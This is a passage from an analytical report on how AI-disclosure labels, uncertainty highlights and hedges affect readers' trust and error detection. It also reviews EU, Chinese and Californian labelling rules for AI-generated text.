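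Using the token to reveal the source's headline and the news organisation's logo was only the first step in checking, and the experiment did not measure whether readers then corrected a mistaken belief. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* recorded whether participants clicked "read more", which is also a small decision. The effect of disclosure depended on whether the news was about politics, health or finance, so an average over all topics could hide opposite reactions.

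### Reach and error

If a label reduces the sharing of accurate and inaccurate posts by the same proportion, the mix of posts people share stays the same. The table uses the earlier feed of 1,000 posts, 200 of them false. It assumes that each post would receive ten shares without labels and that a label reduces a post's shares by 7%, which is close to the TikTok estimate for likes.

| Share of posts with a label | True shares lost | False shares lost | False posts as a share of all sharing |
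|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.0% |
| 30% of true, 30% of false | 168 | 42 | 20.0% |
| 30% of true, 60% of false | 168 | 84 | 19.7% |
| 40% of true, 10% of false | 224 | 14 | 20.3% |

*Invented figures, assuming that labels do not affect unlabelled posts.*

In the second row, people share 42 fewer false posts, but also 168 fewer true ones. The benefit of fewer false posts depends on people sharing less overall. If they share other posts instead, total sharing returns to its earlier level and 20% of shared posts are still false. As with belief, that percentage falls slightly if the labels are mainly on false posts and rises slightly if they are mainly on true ones.

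Subtracting the sharing rate for false posts from the rate for true ones can also give a misleading measure of discernment. Suppose people share 10% of the true posts they see and 5% of the false ones, and a label cuts both rates by a fifth, to 8% and 4%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to four, but the proportion of shared posts that are true stays the same. Studies should report both rates so that readers can see whether a label changed that proportion or only how much people shared.

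The explanations for the behavioural results give little reason to expect labels to reduce engagement with false content in particular. People liked labelled TikTok posts less because they felt less connected to the creator, and avoided labelled advertisements because the advertisements seemed to have taken little effort. Neither reaction depends on whether a claim is true. In the text experiments by Altay and Gilardi and by Li and Yang, labels did not reduce sharing intentions more for false items than for true ones.

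Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that lower engagement could also discourage disclosure. If only honest authors keep disclosing, the feed comes to resemble the case in the last row of the table.

### What a trial on text would need

A trial planned for Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, would supply some of the missing behavioural evidence. In *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, Deng and Qian (2026) proposed to post answers on 40 topics and record clicks, likes, comments and saves. They scheduled the trial for 31 March to 30 April 2026, but its registry entry lists it as "in development" and contains no results.

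The plan has five groups. One sees unlabelled human answers and another sees unlabelled AI answers. The other three see AI answers labelled as AI-generated, as AI-generated and manually revised, or as AI-generated with references. Comparing the unlabelled AI answers with those labelled only as AI-generated best isolates the label's effect. In the last two groups, the answers change along with the label, so a difference could come from the editing or the references rather than the label.

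Deng and Qian expect to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 200 people in each group. By the usual formula, groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 or larger, and fewer effective observations per topic would raise that minimum. More importantly, the plan keeps the quality of the answers equal, which is sensible for measuring a general penalty but means the trial could not show whether a label reduces the spread of wrong answers more than that of right ones.

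Another registered trial, *AI in the Newsroom*, will randomly assign readers of a regional newspaper to articles written by journalists, language models or both, and record clicks and later engagement. It runs until August 2027. It mainly compares kinds of authorship, so it can isolate a label's effect only if some readers see the same article without a label.

A decisive trial would start with texts whose accuracy independent checkers had already rated. The platform would then randomly assign users to see each text with or without a label, and record who opened it, checked its sources and shared it. The main result would be how much the label's effect differed between accurate and inaccurate texts. The researchers should also record what people shared instead of the labeled texts.

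*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes a similar design for misinformation warnings, in which researchers assign labels at random and measure actual clicks, likes and shares. Researchers can build their own feed for the experiment, but people may behave differently there than on a commercial platform. On a commercial platform, researchers can post or advertise like any other user, but they have little control over who sees the posts.

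Because sharing is rare, a trial would need many views, which is another reason to run it with the platform's help. Suppose that 1% of views lead to a share, and that a label cuts this to 0.93% for false texts but has no effect on true ones. Reliably detecting that difference in the label's effect would take about 600,000 views in each of four groups, even if every view were independent.

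## Whether marks inside the text help readers catch errors

A label above a text can at most indicate how much to trust the whole text, but a mark inside it could show readers where to look for a mistake. Marking AI-written sentences changes readers' opinion of the author, but the main experiment on such marks did not test whether readers found errors. In two experiments, colouring words to show a model's uncertainty did not help readers give more correct answers. Plain hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" did better, and marks fitted to fact-checked text look promising in a very small trial.

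### Highlighted AI sentences

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 Japanese readers to rate the writers of short texts, including a news report, an apology letter and a passage from a novel. They then told readers that AI had written or edited a certain percentage of the text, highlighted those sentences, and asked for the ratings again. The higher the percentage, the more the ratings of the writer's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability fell. Trustworthiness and likability ratings fell most for social writing, such as a letter to a friend in hospital. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

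GPT-4o had written every text in full, with minor human corrections, and the researchers' software chose which sentences to highlight at random. Some readers still found a pattern in the highlights. One thought that the AI had taken the technical side and the human the emotional side, and another that the AI's editing had made the sentences shorter. Such readers could presumably also see faults in a highlighted sentence that is no worse than its neighbours.

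The researchers did not ask whether the texts contained errors. Highlighting AI sentences could help readers catch errors if those sentences contained more mistakes than the human ones, since readers would know what to check first. But if the AI had only polished the grammar of sentences whose facts came from the author, the highlights would lead readers to check the wrong sentences.

How fast generated text appears on screen also affects how people judge it. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, had 297 people imagine they were writing with an AI tool. The tool's text appeared in normal order at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, or at 600 words a minute either backwards or with the letters in random order. Participants rated the quality of the text highest when it appeared in normal order at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most people read.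 They trusted the tool less when the text appeared backwards or in random order.

The researchers paired texts with speeds at random, so these differences came from the presentation and not the writing. One participant said that slow text creates the illusion that the computer is working harder, which leads people to assume the answer is accurate. But speed explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings of perceived quality.

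This experiment did not measure error detection either. It also can't show the effect of colour, because the AI's text was red in every version. Zhou and colleagues cite an older study of computer displays in which people understood text better at 30 characters a second than at 15 or 960. Display speed might therefore affect how many mistakes people notice, but researchers would have to plant mistakes in the text to find out.

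### From word probabilities to coloured words

Doubt marks show which parts of an answer may be wrong. The way to make them that takes the least computation is to use the probabilities the model produces as it writes.

Villavicencio and colleagues did this in five steps. They recorded the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote, and discarded punctuation. They then averaged the logarithms over the tokens that make up each word, and converted the average into a score:

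uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

Finally, they shaded each word according to its score. Readers could hover over a word to see its exact score, or set a threshold so that only the most uncertain words stood out.

Suppose a model writes the word "uncertainty" in three pieces, "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.95. The logarithms are −0.11, −0.69 and −0.05, and their average is −0.28. Since exp(−0.28) is about 0.75, the word's uncertainty is about 1 − 0.75, or 25%.

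The probability of the model writing all three pieces is 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.95, or 43%, so without averaging the uncertainty would be 57%. Averaging stops long words from looking doubtful merely because they have many pieces, but it also dilutes a single doubtful piece. If a model is unsure of only one piece of a drug name or a date, the whole word may be shaded only faintly.

A more basic problem is that these scores measure how predictable a word was, not whether the statement is true. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *I'm Not Sure, But* that users may not think of uncertainty this way. A model writing that a dose "starts" at 100 mg might give "starts" a probability of 40%, "begins" 35% and "is" 25%. Whichever verb it picks will have an uncertainty of at least 60%, so the word will be marked in red even though nobody needs to check it.

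False statements can also be highly predictable. A common misconception appears in many of the texts a model is trained on, so the model may give it a high probability. An early mistake can also make later ones predictable. In an experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), one wrong answer concerned a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons. The answer multiplied mass by force instead of dividing force by mass, giving an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared instead of 2. The mistake is in the formula, several lines before the result. Once a model has written "2 × 4", 8 is almost certain to follow, so the wrong result would carry little or no shading.

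Research on programming has produced similar results. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, cite an analysis that found no correlation between a model's confidence scores and errors in its code. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers finished faster when the tool highlighted code that people were likely to edit. Those highlights are closer to what a reader looking for errors needs than highlights based on the model's confidence.

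### Medical answers with three kinds of mark

In a study published in June 2026, Villavicencio and colleagues divided 192 participants into four equal groups, one for each of the three displays and one without marks. All the participants were Americans without medical jobs, and nearly all were graduates. The questions were yes-or-no, and GPT-4o mini wrote the AI's answers.

| Marks | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference (points) | Correct final answers |
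|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 65.7% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | 64.8% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 64.6% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | 61.7% |

The difference between the first two columns shows how well readers separated right answers from wrong ones. It also determines how many questions they got right. On a yes-or-no question, a reader is correct after agreeing with a right answer or disagreeing with a wrong one. Since the AI was right half the time,

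share of correct final answers = 50% + half the difference

For the group without marks, this gives 65.5%, very close to the reported 65.7%.

Shading the words made people agree with the AI about six points more often, whether it was right or wrong. Overall agreement rose from 67.4% to 73.0%, a statistically significant increase. This is the reverse of the uniform penalty, because readers trusted the AI more but didn't get better at telling when it was right. The single score for the whole answer seems to have made readers worse at this, but neither that effect nor any other change in the difference between agreement with right and wrong answers was significant.

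A table in the same paper gives somewhat different percentages, which make the difference 35 points without marks, 30 with word marks, 31 with step marks and 21 with a whole-answer score. Neither set of figures shows a worthwhile benefit from any of the marks.

However, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Each agreement rate comes from about 192 answers, so the margin of error for comparing two differences is roughly 12 points. Word marks could have widened the difference by about 12 points, which would mean six more correct answers in every 100.

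The step marks had a clearer effect on checking. Participants who saw them clicked on links less often (0.32 times per question, against 0.56 without marks) and searched the web less (0.25 against 0.34). One participant explained that the AI tool had already summarised the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the display itself as a form of checking.

The remaining checks were better targeted. Participants who saw step marks searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, while participants without marks showed no significant difference. These searches did not lead to more correct answers, perhaps because the questions were so hard. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the questions wrong. A doubt mark helps only if readers notice it, check the claim, and can work out the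 right answer from what they find.

The marks may also have contained little information. The researchers wanted to reproduce what current models supply, so they did not select answers for the accuracy of their uncertainty scores. They balanced the eight answers for both correctness and level of uncertainty. If wrong answers looked about as uncertain as right ones, readers could not have used the scores to decide which answers to reject, however the scores were displayed. The study would then be a fair test of ordinary scores from GPT-4o mini, but not of accurate marks.

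### Confidence labels that ignore the truth

Warren and colleagues measured how far people follow a confidence label that is unrelated to accuracy. In June 2025, they showed each of 5,151 people a single chatbot answer, right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, the physics problem above or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most participants also saw a label indicating high or low confidence, which was either the word "high" or "low", a figure of 85% or 30%, or source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree".

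People who saw these signs rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.77 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and wrong answers at 3.62. The averages were also 3.77 for answers with a high-confidence sign and 3.62 for those with a low-confidence sign, so the arbitrary signs changed belief about as much as the truth of the answers did.

The two effects were independent, as the label worked about equally well on right and wrong answers. We can therefore estimate what labels that were related to accuracy would have done:

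gap in belief ≈ 0.155 + 0.15 × (share of right answers marked "high" − share of wrong answers marked "high")

In the experiment, about equal shares of right and wrong answers were marked "high", so the labels did not change the gap. If a system marked 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones as "high", the gap would grow to 0.23. Perfect labels would raise it to 0.305, roughly double the gap in the experiment. A model that marked every answer "high" would not help readers, and one that marked wrong answers "high" more often than right ones would narrow the gap.

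Even a gap of 0.305 is less than 8% of the scale's range, so these labels would do little for readers who see them once. People might respond more strongly to a label that had proved reliable over weeks of use, but a bad one might also reduce their trust. After learning whether the answer was right, participants who had seen a sign of high confidence lost an average of 0.57 points of trust, compared with 0.41 for those who had seen a sign of low confidence.

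People may also understand "confidence" in different ways. In eight interviews Warren and colleagues held in March 2025, some people took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One person took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked the answer, so they wouldn't need to. That reading would be dangerous if the score came from the same model that made the mistake.

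### Highlights based on known errors

Do and colleagues tested what readers think of marks that match the errors. In the first of two experiments, 104 IBM employees read an answer to a question about Beyoncé's films, next to a source text that they were told to treat as accurate. The researchers wrote the answer themselves, made about half of it false, and set the scores by hand by comparing each part of the answer with the source.

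Participants compared several designs for marking an answer. One coloured all the text on a scale from red (unsupported) to green (supported), another highlighted only the parts that scored below 0.5, and a third added the scores as numbers. Each design had a version that marked single terms and a version that marked phrases. Participants preferred the version that coloured every phrase, and found it easier to judge the answer's accuracy with those marks than with none. Participants in a second experiment, which used a different scenario, had the same preference. The two experiments had 208 participants in total.

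These are ratings of how easy the task felt, and the experiments did not count the errors people found. Participants always saw the plain version first, so they had already read the answer and the source when the colours appeared.

Surprisingly, the marks increased trust in the AI even though half of its answer was false. People may reasonably trust a system more when it shows its own mistakes. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration* reports a more encouraging detail.

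In an earlier 2024 paper on the same kinds of design, participants who had first rated the faulty answer as accurate lowered their trust once the marks exposed its errors. Part of that drop may be regression to the mean, since people who give unusually high ratings the first time tend to give lower ones the second time.

Hand-made scores represent a best case, because anyone who knew the errors this precisely could correct them. Another option is to hide doubtful content. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) used a survey of 148 people to compare highlighting such content with removing it or making it vague. Warren and colleagues cite evidence that removing false content can increase trust. But readers can't check hidden content, and if the scores are wrong, the system will delete true statements without telling them.

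Marks can also show which parts of an answer are supported, instead of which are doubtful. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in their answers that came from the question. Under time pressure, the highlights helped people recognise right answers faster and more accurately. But when the model was wrong, the highlights tended to convince people that it was right. An answer can repeat every fact in the question correctly and still reason badly from them, as the physics answer did with its 2 kg and 4 newtons.

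### Hedges and standing notices

Hedges in simple words have produced some of the better results. In a June 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, and for some of them, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. Villavicencio and colleagues later adapted this design.

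First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people agree with the AI less often and answer correctly more often. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant.

The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers added hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so a hedge was no clue that an answer was wrong. If the hedges had lowered agreement equally for right and wrong answers, accuracy would have stayed the same, according to the formula above. An exploratory analysis suggests that people became less likely to accept wrong answers in particular.

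A likely explanation is that the hedge prompted participants, who could use any source, to look elsewhere, and that they used what they found to decide whether to believe the AI. If so, a mark unrelated to errors can still help, as long as readers respond by checking and can find out whether the AI is right.

Bo and colleagues' April 2025 experiment offers some support for this. One of its two tasks used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers tested the standing notice, the highlighted words, and advice that explained the reasoning without stating the answer.

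| Advice on LSAT questions | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a standing notice | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Only the standing notice improved the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). Highlighting uncertain words made people follow less advice overall, so they avoided some errors but also missed some good answers. In the other task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, nothing improved the ratio significantly.

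A reader who doubts the AI's answer to an LSAT question can work it out from the question itself, but can't check an estimate of the number of beans in a jar from a photograph that hides many of them. This difference fits the idea that warnings work by prompting people to check. It fits less well with the finding that people who saw the notice spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't.

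The notice's success may also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio 12 times, since they tested each of three interventions once on the LSAT and at three cut-offs for the jars, and a single result at p = 0.04 is not strong evidence. The share of correct final answers did not differ significantly between the groups. Bo and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is always there. Regular chatbot users have already seen such notices many times.

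On the LSAT questions, people who saw the highlights also gained more confidence after making the wrong decision about the advice than after making the right one. Compared with people who saw the advice without highlights, they rated it as less accurate and less helpful, and spent longer on it. The researchers had told the highlight group that red meant "uncertain", but not that the colours came from word probabilities.

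### Marks fitted to fact-checked text

Word probabilities can be more useful as raw material for an estimate of accuracy. For *U-Lens* (2026), Mei, Liu and colleagues collected 150 long answers from an open model, Qwen3-8B, and extracted 7,059 words, sentences and passages from them. Another AI model searched the web and labelled each item as supported or unsupported. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that estimates, from the probabilities and the type of item, how likely an item is to be supported:

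priority for checking = 1 − estimated probability of support

The finished system highlights the highest-priority items, ranks them in a list, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. In a trial published in July 2026, 18 people used it to check a long answer before passing it on to an imaginary teammate. They could make only five checks. They also did the task with a simpler version that labelled the support for each sentence as low, medium or high.

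With the full system, people wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the simpler version. They finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged 72.5% of the checked statements correctly, compared with 62.5% with the simpler version, but this difference was not significant with so few participants. People still misjudged more than a quarter of the statements they checked with the full system, even though nearly all of those statements contained errors.

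The trial can't show how much of this came from better scores, because both versions used the same statistical model. The full system also had finer marks, a ranked list and explanations, any of which could have made the difference. No group worked without marks for comparison. The researchers counted wasted checks but not missed errors, so a system could do very well by marking only a few obvious mistakes.

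Six participants worried that jumping between marked items gave them a fragmented understanding of the text. One said they would never check a sentence the system had not marked, even if it contained an error.

### How closely marks must follow errors

Marks that fall mainly on errors can help readers directly. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, high-confidence labels raised readers' belief and low-confidence labels lowered it, so the labels' value depended on how often they were right. Marks unrelated to errors can help only by making people check. This seems to have worked with the hedges that Kim and colleagues tested, but not with the coloured words that Villavicencio and colleagues tested.

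Those two experiments may have had different results because they used different kinds of marks. One used "I'm not sure, but", an ordinary phrase that needs no instructions, and it stood out because half of the answers didn't have it. In the other, every answer had some kind of score, and most people have never had to interpret a shade of red behind a word. The difficulty of the questions doesn't obviously explain the difference, since both experiments used hard medical questions and let people search the web. Chance may also have contributed, as both effects were modest.

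An experiment could separate these explanations by varying how closely the marks match the errors, from no connection to a near-perfect match, while keeping the marks' appearance the same. It should include a group that sees no marks, and count the errors readers catch, the errors they miss and the true statements they reject.

Studies should also vary the share of errors in the text, because it affects how useful even a good mark is. The table is for a hypothetical system that marks 60% of false statements and 20% of true ones.

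| False statements in the text | Marked statements that are false | Unmarked statements that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 25% | 5% |
| 2% | 6% | 1% |

*Invented figures.*

In the experiments by Kim, Villavicencio, Bo, Do and their colleagues, about half of the material was wrong, as in the first row. At that error rate, a reader who checks a marked statement will usually find a mistake. If the same system marked text from a model that is wrong 2% of the time, 94 of every 100 marked statements would be true, and many readers would soon stop checking. As models make fewer mistakes, marks have to become more selective for marked statements to remain worth checking.

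The system misses 40% of the false statements in every row, so a reader who checks only the marked text will find at most 60% of the errors. They may also trust the unmarked text more than before, as participants apparently did when most of the words in a medical answer had little shading. Whether the marks help this reader depends on how many of those errors they would have caught by reading the whole text with ordinary care.

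## What the evidence implies for disclosure rules

EU law requires a label on AI-written text only if the text informs the public about matters of public interest and no person has checked it and taken responsibility for it. China requires labels on much more text, while California's law doesn't cover text. The evidence on readers supports narrow, clearly worded labels over broad ones, although none of the text experiments tested a label that marks only unchecked writing.

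### The EU duty on text

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets different duties for providers and deployers. Providers, who supply AI systems, must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks in the output. Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use these systems, must visibly label deepfakes and some text. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

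The duty on text applies when a deployer publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these terms. Text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of readers can see it, so a chatbot's news summary shown only to the user who requested it needs no label. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people may debate. An unreviewed AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision needs a label, but a fantasy novel does not.

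The duty to label covers articles that AI partly rewrote as well as those it wrote entirely. It doesn't apply to people who post for personal, non-professional reasons or to platforms that only host what others post. Much of the AI text in a social media feed is therefore outside the rule.

The exemption has two conditions. Someone must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission says the reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must examine the substance, which includes checking the facts. A spell-check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system isn't enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

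### The Code, the icons and the December deadline

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* of 10 June 2026 (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is a voluntary way to comply. It sets out one group of commitments for providers and another for deployers. By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed it (European Commission, 2026). The signatories of the providers' section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

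Deployers who sign the Code must use the EU icon or an equivalent label. The icon shows the capital letters "AI", alone or with the word "generated" or "modified". For text, the Code suggests putting the icon above the body, near the headline or in a note at the beginning. In the German nutrition experiment and the British basic income experiment, the label came below the text, so labels that follow the Code may be easier to notice, and any effect they have on belief could be larger. Using the icon is optional and "does not establish legal compliance by itself", according to the Commission, as quoted in Smashing Magazine. A barely visible icon or a note in the footer would not comply.

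Since a grace period ended on 2 December 2026, providers of generative systems that were on the EU market before 2 August have also had to add hidden, machine-readable marks to their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The deadline did not affect visible labels on text, which deployers had been required to add since August. Nobody has to go back and label text generated before then.

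The EU's documents differ on whether disclosure should calibrate trust. The Code's drafters write that visible labels inform people of a text's artificial origin and aren't meant to indicate how trustworthy it is. But the European Commission expects that notifying chatbot users that they are talking to an AI will help them "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists avoiding overreliance as another purpose of these notices.

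The evidence supports the Code's more modest aim. A notice that applies to every answer can't tell readers which ones to doubt. In the policy conversations with a chatbot, disclosing that it was an AI did not detectably change how far people moved towards the chatbot's position.

### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover text as well as images, audio, video and virtual scenes. AI chat and writing services must place a visible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle of the text, or in the interface around it. The measures contain no general exemption for text that an editor has checked.

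Chinese platforms also have to check what users upload. They must label a post as AI-generated if its metadata indicates this, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform has found only traces of AI. The third label closely resembles the suspicious label in the Bilibili experiment, which made viewers more inclined to avoid the content than a definite label did.

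California's AI Transparency Act, as amended by AB 853, took effect in the same week as the EU rule, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The act covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users must embed hidden disclosures in this content and offer users the option of a visible one.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
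| In force since | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Visible label on text | On public-interest text without human review | On text from AI chat and writing services | Not required |
| Hidden mark in text | Required, with exceptions | Required in the metadata of text files | Not required |
| Who adds the visible label | The publisher | The AI service, and platforms for uploads | – |

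The experiments with Chinese science posts and health texts are the most relevant to China's rule, because the rule puts labels on health advice whether or not the advice is sound. If the crossover in Lin and Zhang's experiment is real, such labels could make false health claims more credible. But Li and Yang's larger experiment found no such effect on perceived accuracy, so one result from eight posts is not enough reason to abandon the rule. The government could settle the question fairly cheaply by testing its own label on many true and false texts.

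### Labelling all AI text or only unchecked text

A rule that covers all AI text is simple, and it best serves readers who want to know how everything they read was made. It also labels a large amount of accurate writing. Since readers tend to reduce their trust in true and false text equally when it is labeled, honest publishers lose trust and readers get little help from the label.

Under the EU's exemption, if publishers comply, a label indicates both that AI produced or altered the text and that nobody properly checked it. The lack of checking is probably much more informative about accuracy than the use of AI. Suppose that publishers put out 1,000 AI-written articles on public matters and editors review 700 of them. If 3% of the reviewed articles and 12% of the others contain a serious falsehood, a labelled article is four times as likely to contain one as an unlabelled AI-written article.

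| Rule and compliance | Labelled articles with a falsehood | Unlabelled AI articles with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Label all AI articles, full compliance | 5.7% | – |
| Label unreviewed articles, full compliance | 12% | 3% |
| Label unreviewed articles, worst half evade | 4% | 6% |

*Invented figures. In the last row, 20% of the articles by evaders contain a falsehood, compared with 4% of the other unreviewed articles.*

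If all publishers comply, the EU rule separates the riskier articles from the safer ones, which a label on everything can't do. Readers who penalise all labelled text equally would then become better calibrated across all the articles. In the last row, the careless publishers don't label their articles, so labelled articles are slightly safer than unlabelled ones. How well a narrow rule works therefore depends more on enforcement than on what readers know about AI.

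Altay and Gilardi found that readers tend to assume text labeled "AI-generated" was produced without human involvement. That assumption is often wrong when platforms label every use of AI, but it would be much more accurate if they labeled only text that no human had reviewed.

The EU icon doesn't show that the text is unreviewed. Readers who see "AI generated" above an article can't know that a checked article would have needed no label, unless they know the law. They may also assume that unlabelled articles are human-written. Wording such as "AI-generated, not checked by an editor" would give readers the more useful fact. It might not reduce trust much further, since participants who were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article rated headlines about the same as those who saw the bare label. No experiment has tested this wording on true and false texts.

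Regulators could also require harm labels on false text, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Harm labels lower belief in falsehoods more than AI labels do, but few governments would want a law that makes officials decide which texts are false.

### "AI-generated" or wording that states the human part

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, told the EU's working group on the Code that readers assume content with a bare label was produced automatically, without human supervision. It recommended more detailed labels that state what the AI did, what data it used and what people did to make the content trustworthy. The final Code only encourages signatories to distinguish "generated" from "modified" and to describe what AI changed.

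There is decent evidence that graded wording limits the loss of average trust. The penalty on headlines was no longer significant when participants learned of a journalist's part in the article, and "AI-enhanced" reduced engagement with Instagram profiles less than "AI-generated" did. But detail can also put people off. Few of the laboratory readers would subscribe after seeing detailed disclosures about articles written largely by AI.

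These results are compatible if readers respond to what a disclosure tells them about the human contribution. A sentence that credits a journalist reassures them, while a long account of the AI's role may draw attention to how little a person did. None of the experiments shows that graded wording helps readers separate true text from false, and "Edited by our staff" would reassure readers even if the staff had missed an error.

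The EU's exemption makes this choice matter less in practice, because text that a journalist has checked usually needs no label. A newspaper that voluntarily labels such an article only as "AI-generated" loses some trust and probably misinforms readers about who was responsible. If a newspaper wants to disclose AI use in a checked article, the evidence favours a short sentence that says what people did as well as what the AI did.

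"Modified" is also a broad category, since it covers articles in which AI rewrote one paragraph or most of them. The Code allows publishers to label only the part that AI generated or altered, which is more precise. But readers may then check the labelled part and trust the rest too much, as with highlighted sentences.

In another submission, AlgoSoc proposed a quality label describing the policies and safeguards behind AI-assisted content. It cited a study in which certification labels increased trust and willingness to use AI. But a badly run certification scheme would also increase trust, so this result doesn't show that quality labels calibrate it. Quality labels could calibrate trust if an independent body verified the safeguards and withdrew the label from publishers who broke their promises.

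### An icon alone or an icon with words

Whether to add words to an icon is the easiest of the design choices. The Commission had the EU icons tested in several member states for noticeability, clarity and trust. All the designs were easy to notice, but those with words such as "modified" did significantly better on both noticeability and clarity, according to Bontcheva and colleagues. Respondents said that explicit text made the nature of the content less ambiguous. Under the Code, the methods and findings are to be published.

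The result is consistent with the confusion over the sparkle icon. Words also work better than icons for blind readers if screen readers can detect them. The Code requires labels that assistive technologies can detect.

A more noticeable label doesn't necessarily calibrate readers' trust better. It has a larger average effect on trust, which helps when most labeled text is unsound but does more harm when most of it is sound. Regulators should therefore decide which texts must carry the label before trying to make it as conspicuous as possible.

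### Adding a warning to verify

Lin and Zhang recommend combining AI labels with a reminder to verify the content, but they did not test this. No experiment has compared an origin label with the same label plus a warning on both true and false text. The nearest evidence is mixed. Reminding people to verify a chatbot's answers to law school admission questions may have improved their reliance on it, but a longer label with a warning did not significantly change how believable students found AI images. On the simulated video site, "Suspected AI, please verify" made people more inclined to avoid the content, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone verified it.

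A reminder can improve discernment only if readers act on it and can find out what is true. "Please verify" above an article on a drug's side effects doesn't explain how to check the claims. A link to the drug regulator's page would make checking much easier. In Toff and Simon's experiment, a list of sources also removed most of the loss of trust in the outlet, so publishers would have their own reason to provide one. However, a list of sources doesn't prove that an article is accurate, and an AI system can invent references.

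A rule-maker could test the idea with four versions of the same page: no label, the origin label alone, the reminder alone, and both together. Half of the texts should be false, and some versions should link to a source that shows whether the text is true. The main outcomes would be discernment and the number of readers who opened the link. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the Commission's AI Office, which oversees the Code, plans to review it at least every two years, and it could use the results then.

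### Why honest writers may not disclose

Disclosure rules rely heavily on writers and publishers to report their own use of AI, and many have good reason not to. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested how disclosing AI use affects trust in people and organisations, such as professors, analysts and investment funds. In all 13 experiments, which had more than 3,000 participants in total, participants had less trust in those who disclosed their AI use than in those who did not. According to the summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, disclosure made the work seem less legitimate, and trust fell whether or not participants already suspected AI use.

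These experiments measured trust in the person who disclosed AI use, not belief in a text, so they don't show that readers would reject accurate claims. But trust in the person often matters more for the incentive to disclose, because a consultant who loses a client's confidence is worse off even if the client believes the whole report.

Schilke and Reimann also found that making disclosure mandatory did not remove the penalty, and that being exposed by someone else cost even more trust than disclosing. A writer who cares only about trust will therefore hide AI use if

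chance of exposure × trust lost if exposed < trust lost by disclosing

If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, a writer keeps more trust on average by hiding AI use whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. With a 10% chance, exposure would have to reduce trust ten times as much as disclosure to make disclosure the better choice. Most readers can't identify AI text reliably, so the chance of exposure is probably low for a competent writer who removes the obvious signs.

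People who disclose AI use despite the incentive to hide it tend to be conscientious, and they suffer a penalty that others avoid. Over time, this could leave labels mainly on careful work. Rule-makers can encourage disclosure by making detection more likely, fining those who hide AI use, or reducing the penalty for honest disclosure, perhaps through wording that credits human work.

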